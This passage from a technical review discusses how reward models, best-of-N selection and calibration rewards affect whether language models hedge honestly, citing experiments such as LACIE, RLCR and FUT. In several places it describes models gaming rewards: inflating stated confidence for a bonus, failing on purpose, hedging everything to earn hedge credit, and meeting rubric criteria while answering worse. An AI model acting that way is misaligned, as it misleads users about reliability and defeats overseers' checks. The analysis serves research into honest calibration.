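A bonus that depends on crossing a threshold can do more damage. If a model receives a bonus of 0.2 for reporting at least 90% confidence, it gains by reporting 90% for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, because the extra miscalibration penalty is only 0.16. Lovén and colleagues were considering a bonus for getting approval to act, not raters' preference for a confident tone, but the algebra is the same whatever the source of the bonus.

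Inflation of this size is also slow to detect. By the formula in their proof, catching a 10-point exaggeration takes about 600 checked answers with the same stated confidence, if the risks of a false alarm and a miss are each kept to 5% or less.

Giving the Brier score more weight makes the shift smaller. But if the developer doubles that weight and changes nothing else, the model can again earn more reward on hard questions by failing on purpose. So the developer has to raise the weight on correctness too, which leaves the quality score with less influence on everything it was supposed to improve, including clarity and relevance.

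Without a calibration reward to limit it, a model's confidence can rise almost to 100%, as it did for one model in Leng and colleagues' control run.

### Separating the reporter from the answerer

Lovén and colleagues propose using one part of the system to answer and another to report how likely the answer is to be right. Training may reward the first part for pleasing people or getting approval, but it rewards the second only by the Brier score. Since approval doesn't affect the second part's reward, its best report is the true probability.

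The argument assumes that the reporter has as much information as the answerer about how likely the answer is to be correct. Small errors in the reported probability can also matter more than their effect on the Brier score suggests. A typical error of 10 percentage points adds only about 0.01 to the score, because the score squares the error. But if the system acts only on answers whose reported probability is above a threshold, the number of answers that fall on the wrong side of it grows in direct proportion to the error.

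Several experiments have tried some form of separation:

- **A second model.** Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on new tasks, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. It also requires running two large models.
- **The critic.** Some reinforcement learning methods already train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will get. When Wu and colleagues used this prediction as a confidence score, calibration error on the hard maths problems was 0.06, better than the 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA it was 0.67, much worse than the 0.46 for stated confidence.
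- **Separate rewards within one model.** Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, had a model write a solution and then a confidence report. Correctness determined only the updates to the solution, and the Brier score only the updates to the report.

The third approach needs a fair way to compare reports, because a report on a wrong solution tends to score worse however careful it is. Suppose a model solves a problem four times. It reports 80% confidence in each of two right solutions, and both reports score −0.04. It reports 40% and 50% confidence in two wrong solutions, and those reports score −0.16 and −0.25. The 40% report falls below the average of about −0.12, although it was the more honest of the two reports on wrong solutions. Pavlenko and colleagues therefore compare reports on wrong solutions only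 with each other, and do the same for right ones. Their method matched RLCR in accuracy and calibration on maths, without requiring anyone to design a combined reward.

The separation is only partial because the same weights produce both the solution and the report. More importantly, none of these experiments rewarded the answerer for sounding confident. They show that a separate reporter can be about as accurate as a combined one, but not that its reports would stay honest if the answerer were rewarded that way.

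Separating the answerer from the reporter can also give the user conflicting signals, for example if the answerer learns to write "definitely" because raters like it and the reporter adds "60%". To prevent this, the reporter would need some control over the answer's wording, or the quality score would have to ignore tone. PPO-C partly addressed this by hiding the confidence score from the reward model.

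### From numbers to wording

All the calibration rewards described so far score a stated numerical confidence, so they may not change how ordinary answers are worded. Kalai and colleagues point out that numbers can also sound odd in conversation, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

Models' ordinary wording poorly reflects even obvious reasons for doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question lacked a necessary detail and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance.

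A method that trains the wording itself comes from Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE*. It rewards a model for being believed when it is right and doubted when it is wrong. They built the training data from 10,000 trivia questions:

1. A "speaker" model answers each question several times and expresses its confidence in its own words.
2. A program removes the answer itself from the text, so that "I'm fairly sure it was Edmund Barton" keeps only the wording around the name.
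3. A "listener" model reads what is left and decides whether to accept the answer. It can't check the facts, so it has to go by how confident the speaker sounds.
4. A comparison with the answer key shows whether the listener was right to accept or reject.
5. The speaker trains with DPO on pairs of its own answers, ranked by the outcome.

The two best outcomes, which count equally, are that the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst.

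Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training improved how well the listener's acceptance separated right answers from wrong ones, by an average of 20.7 points on a 100-point scale. In a test with 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones. The trained models hedged more when unsure, and sounded more authoritative and gave more detail when they were right.

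This is the most direct evidence that training can make the wording of answers more honest. But the ranking has a weakness similar to that of the Brier score alone. It ranks a wrong answer that sounds doubtful highest, above a right answer that sounds equally doubtful. Fein and colleagues' proposed order for reward models places the right answer above the wrong one. In principle, a model could do well under LACIE by giving wrong answers hesitantly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their models declined to answer more questions, which made the remaining answers more reliable but reduced the total number of right answers.

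The ranking also gives the speaker a reason to sound convincing above some level of confidence and unconvincing below it, but no reason to word a 70% answer differently from a 95% one. One fix would be to convert the wording into a probability, as Tao and colleagues' small model does, and apply the RLCR reward to that probability. The trained model might then learn phrases that the converter misreads, so people would have to check that they understood the hedges the same way the converter did.

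### Questions without an answer key

RLCR and LACIE both require a way to check whether an answer is right. Maths and trivia questions have answer keys, but a biography or a piece of medical advice may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one could count any answer containing a falsehood as an error. But most long answers might fail by that standard, and readers couldn't tell from a single confidence figure which sentence to doubt.

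Wu and colleagues trained a model to score its confidence in each step of a maths solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. They first multiplied the step scores to get a score for the whole solution, but this can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is a sensible score for a wrong solution, even if 80% was far too high for the faulty steps. They then used the lowest step score instead, which pushes the model to find its weakest step.

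The second method worked better for individual steps. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was right, its separation score was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplying and 0.62 before training. The critic didn't help with individual steps, because its confidence fell when the solution ran into a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

This approach still needs a final answer to check, which a biography doesn't have. A language model could judge each claim instead, but then the reward would train the answering model to predict the judge's approval. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the judge approves every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The judge will approve it 70% of the time, so under RLCR the answering model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 70% confidence. If the judge is also more likely to approve a wrong answer when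 it sounds confident, its approval becomes an unintended bonus for confidence, and the shift that Lovén and colleagues describe returns.

For advice or matters of taste, there may be no fact to check a stated probability against. A calibration reward can then apply only to the factual claims in the answer, and the rest of the wording depends on what raters prefer and reward models score highly.

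## How can honest hedges survive ranking and filtering?

The most direct way to protect honest hedges is to add them after selection, by choosing an answer first and then wording it to match its reliability. Developers can also cancel the selector's penalty on hedging, select less aggressively, or specify how much credit a justified hedge should get. Researchers have tested parts of each approach, mostly for other purposes. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of them preserves honest hedges when a reward model that penalizes hedging selects the answers.

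Developers can combine these protections with removing the hedging direction from a reward model, warning a judge about tone, or training with a calibration reward.

### Choose first, word the confidence afterwards

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers and strip the expressions of doubt from each.
2. Let the selector choose among the stripped answers.
3. Count how many of the candidates agree with the chosen one.
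4. Reword the chosen answer with a hedge that conveys that share.

Suppose a model answers the Ken Noda question eight times. Five answers say he was 20, two say 19 and one says 22. If the selector picks 20, five of the eight answers agree with it, or 62.5%. The scale in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* assigns "likely" to anything from 55% to 70%, so the user reads "Ken Noda was likely 20."

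The 62.5% is slightly too high because it counts the chosen answer as agreeing with itself. Leaving that answer out gives 4 of 7, or 57%, which is still "likely". If the selector tends to pick the most common answer, the winner's curse also inflates the share, and measuring agreement on a fresh batch of samples would correct that. Agreement can also differ from accuracy. If answers with this much agreement are right only 45% of the time, the correct term on the scale is "possible".

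Yeh, Dong and colleagues came closest to testing the whole procedure in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). They sampled 20 answers per question from five open models, grouped them by meaning and took one from the largest group. They used questions with known answers to correct the figure for agreement among the answers, looked up hedges that readers should interpret as the corrected figure, and had a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges. The calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59% when they fitted and tested the correction on the same question set, and by 30% to 62% when they tested it on a different set. The method also beat simply asking the model to hedge.

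However, that test used three small language models in place of human readers and chose answers by majority vote. A reward model could select an answer that few candidates support. If it selected 19 for Noda's age, the scale would produce "It is unlikely that Ken Noda was 19", which isn't a useful answer. A better system would reconsider the choice or answer "I don't know".

The first step, stripping the hedges, is also untested and could change what an answer claims. In "This drug may cause drowsiness", "may" means that the drug makes some patients drowsy and not others, so removing it makes the sentence false for many patients.

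A model can't exploit this procedure by hedging everything, because its own hedges never reach the user. But it could get confident wording by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong, and reinforcement learning already pushes models towards repeating the same answer, so developers would need to refit the correction after each round of training.

### Training a model to write such hedges itself

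Sampling and rewriting every answer takes a lot of compute. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which does this work once and trains the model on the result. Eikema, Ilia and their co-authors sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of hard factual questions. For each answer, they computed the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it, and had a second model rewrite the answer with a hedge to match. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the hedged answers, including those that conflicted with most of the others, so that it would learn to hedge without changing how often it gave each answer.

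The table uses the faithfulness measure of Yona and colleagues, on which a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After FUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The gains for OLMo 2 13B carried over to two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. But the trained model called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions. These hedges are faithful, since the model's samples rarely agreed, but a reader or a judge could take them as denials. GPT-4o may have read the "Seems unlikely" hedges in EMBER that way.

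FUT did less well in a comparison by the developers of a competing two-stage method. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a faithful confidence score to each sentence, then had another model turn the scores into hedges. On average over ten datasets, FUT raised Qwen3-8B's faithfulness from 0.54 to 0.67 but cut its accuracy from 55% to 38%, while the two-stage method reached 0.83 faithfulness and 57% accuracy. FUT left Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy unchanged at 31%. Human annotators found the two-stage hedges more natural than FUT's in 98% of comparisons. These results favour keeping the confidence estimate separate from its wording.

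Neither paper tested what happens when a reward model selects among the hedged answers. FUT should hold up fairly well under best-of-N, because every sample carries a hedge that depends on its content. If five of eight samples say "likely 20" and the others give different answers marked "unlikely", the selector has no unhedged version of the same guess to choose. A selector that penalizes doubt would tend to pick the most common answer, which is often a reasonable choice. Preference training could still remove the hedges, so doing FUT last would be safer.

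### Cancel the penalty and no more

Shapira and colleagues derived a change to the reward that stops training from making flattery more common, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's mistake. They did not test it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced flattery under best-of-N.

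Applying the formula to hedging is an extension of their work. The unwanted behaviour is now the plain answer, and it is simpler to give hedged answers a bonus than to penalise plain ones:

bonus = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m_plain ÷ m_hedged))

Here β is the training pressure, as before, and m is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's plain or hedged answers. If the reward model subtracts a fixed penalty c for every hedge and otherwise scores all answers the same, the bonus is exactly c.

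The formula is more useful when hedges vary in quality. In the earlier example, plain answers score 1, while nine in ten hedged answers score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Hedged answers score 0.7 lower on average, but at β = 0.5 a bonus of 0.40 is enough to keep the hedging rate at 30%. At β = 2, the few excellent hedged answers already make hedging more common, so no bonus is needed.

A bonus for hedged answers should let the hedging rate fall if training also makes the model more accurate, because some hedges are then no longer needed. In the earlier example, selection tripled the weight of right answers and cut the weight of hedged ones to a third. Keeping 80% of answers hedged would require a bonus that multiplies the weight of hedged answers by 4. Computing the bonus separately for right and wrong answers gives a factor of 3, which exactly cancels the bias against hedging and lets the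 hedging rate fall to 75%. This method requires an answer key, at least for the questions used to set the bonus.

Best-of-N is much more sensitive to errors in the size of the bonus. Suppose a judge takes 0.1 points off for a hedge, all answers are otherwise equal, and the model hedges 30% of its samples. With four samples, a bonus of 0.09 leaves 0.8% of the selected answers hedged, the same as no bonus, while a bonus of 0.11 leaves 76% hedged. The change is more gradual when answers also differ in other ways, but a developer should still measure the result instead of relying on the formula.

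The bonus also depends on a program that recognises hedges, and a model can learn to produce whatever that program counts as a hedge. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that rewarding hedges can make answers worse. In four fifths of the training pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions. In the other fifth, the answers were equally correct and the preferred one was hedged. A Llama model trained on the resulting reward first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges, such as "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino" in reply to a riddle.

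Even a minority preference for hedging can produce a model that hedges everything, so a bonus for hedging should apply only where a hedge is justified, such as on questions where the model's sampled answers disagree.

### Select less aggressively

Viswanathan and colleagues reduced the problem by making the reward coarser. They ran the reward model several times with small random parts of it switched off to measure how noisy its scores were. They then grouped answers with similar scores into tiers and gave every answer in a tier the same reward. In the riddle experiment, tiers limited hedging and preserved the model's ability to follow instructions.

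Tiers should reduce a small bias against hedging in the same way, provided the system breaks ties at random. They can't fix a bias as large as the ones Fein and colleagues measured, because tiers wide enough to offset it would often put right and wrong answers in the same tier.

Another option is to keep the scores but choose less strictly. Two papers propose ways to do this, under the names "hedging" and "caution". Both terms refer to how answers are selected, and neither paper tested the wording of answers.

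*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies soft best-of-N, which samples N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's score. The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Suppose three plain answers score 1 and one hedged answer scores 0.9. Ordinary best-of-four never picks the hedged answer, while soft selection with λ = 1 picks it 23% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. If the hedged answer scored 0, its chance would fall to 11%. At this λ, a small penalty for hedging therefore only slightly lowers a hedged answer's chance of being picked, whereas under ordinary best-of-N the same penalty can rule it out.

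The paper's method for choosing λ, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers scored by both the reward model and a more trusted measure. It finds the point at which relying more on the reward model stops improving the trusted score. In one simulation, the reward model was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, yet with about 50 candidates the tuned method beat ordinary best-of-N by roughly 10% on true quality. Tuning would protect hedges only if the trusted measure rewarded them. If that measure penalised doubt as the reward model does, tuning could select against hedges more strongly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a later method in the same family and tests it on maths and questions about images.

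Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead subtract points for unfamiliar answers, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is unusual. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers:

| Question set | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Familiarity only, N = 512 |
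|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but if a model rarely hedges, the penalty may also lower a hedged answer's score just because the answer is unusual. Training the small network on answers that include honest hedges might prevent this.

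None of these methods can distinguish a justified hedge from a needless one. If the base model hedges everything, softer selection will preserve the needless hedges too.

### Say what a justified hedge is worth

Some developers already tell their models to express uncertainty. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version, and avoiding factual errors as a user-level rule, which carries more authority.

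A grader needs something more specific, because a general instruction doesn't say how to compare a hedged answer with a plain one. Suppose a rubric gives these points:

- correct and plain: 10
- correct and hedged: 8
- wrong and hedged: 3
- wrong and plain: 0

An answer with probability p of being right scores 10p on average if plain and 3 + 5p if hedged, so hedging scores higher when p is below 60%. In general, if a hedge gains w points on a wrong answer and loses c points on a right one, the threshold is w/(w + c). If hedging a right answer lost no points, the threshold would be 100%, and the model would do best by hedging every answer it wasn't certain of. The rule therefore needs a small penalty for hedging right answers.

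These points work only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, one could give it the number of candidate answers that agreed and ask whether the wording fits that level of agreement. This seems promising but is untested.

Telling graders to disregard tone is a weaker rule because, like the warnings described earlier, it could at best make them neutral about hedges. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, instructs judges to ignore whether an answer is formal, casual, friendly or academic.

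Models can also exploit rubrics that add up points for separate criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics of this kind. The trained model covered more of the criteria, but its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria kept out of training. One response did not tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters in. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the lost appropriateness.

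A separate point for "expresses uncertainty" would encourage the same behaviour, since a model could earn it with a stock disclaimer. A better rule would award the point only if the answer hedges the doubtful claim and states the well-established ones plainly. The medical rubric proposed in 2026 partly does this by giving generic hedges less credit than specific ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random subset of the criteria at each step so that a model can't rely on any one of them. This would weaken the incentive to add disclaimers, but also the incentive to hedge honestly.

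### Audit the selector and its output

Any of these protections could fail without affecting accuracy, so a developer needs to test for hedging directly:

1. **Count hedges in the training pairs.** An accidental imbalance can matter. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model trained on pairs whose preferred answers happened to be more hedged became more sensitive to hedging. On other pairs, the correlation between its preference and the difference in hedge words was 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the original model.
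2. **Score matched answers.** Write each answer in four versions: correct or wrong, plain or hedged. Use several kinds of hedge, including a stated probability and a reason for doubt, and add a neutral phrase of the same length as a control. The most telling figure is how often a hedged wrong answer beats the plain version.
3. **Run the real selection.** Compare single samples with the selected answers at the N used in practice. Record accuracy, the hedging rate among right and wrong answers, and the Brier score after converting the wording to probabilities.
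4. **Repeat the test after any repair or further training.** As Lamparth and colleagues showed, a fixed set of answers can't reveal whether a repair has simply moved the pressure elsewhere.

The third step needs separate rates for right and wrong answers because a model that hedges everything would otherwise look excellent. The earlier example with easy and hard questions shows the difference:

| Answers | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Gap |
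|---|---|---|---|
| Single samples | 54.5% | 15.4% | 39 points |
| Best of 8, judge breaks ties against hedges | 11.4% | 3.2% | 8 points |
| Every answer hedged | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The test needs a fair number of wrong answers to be informative. With 400, the margin of error on the share that are hedged is about 5 percentage points. At the 22% error rate in this example, collecting 400 wrong answers takes roughly 1,800 questions.

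A selector could still pass the test by learning to accept the particular hedges in it. Keeping some phrases and questions out of development makes that harder, as does having people read a sample of the selected answers and estimate how likely each one is to be right.
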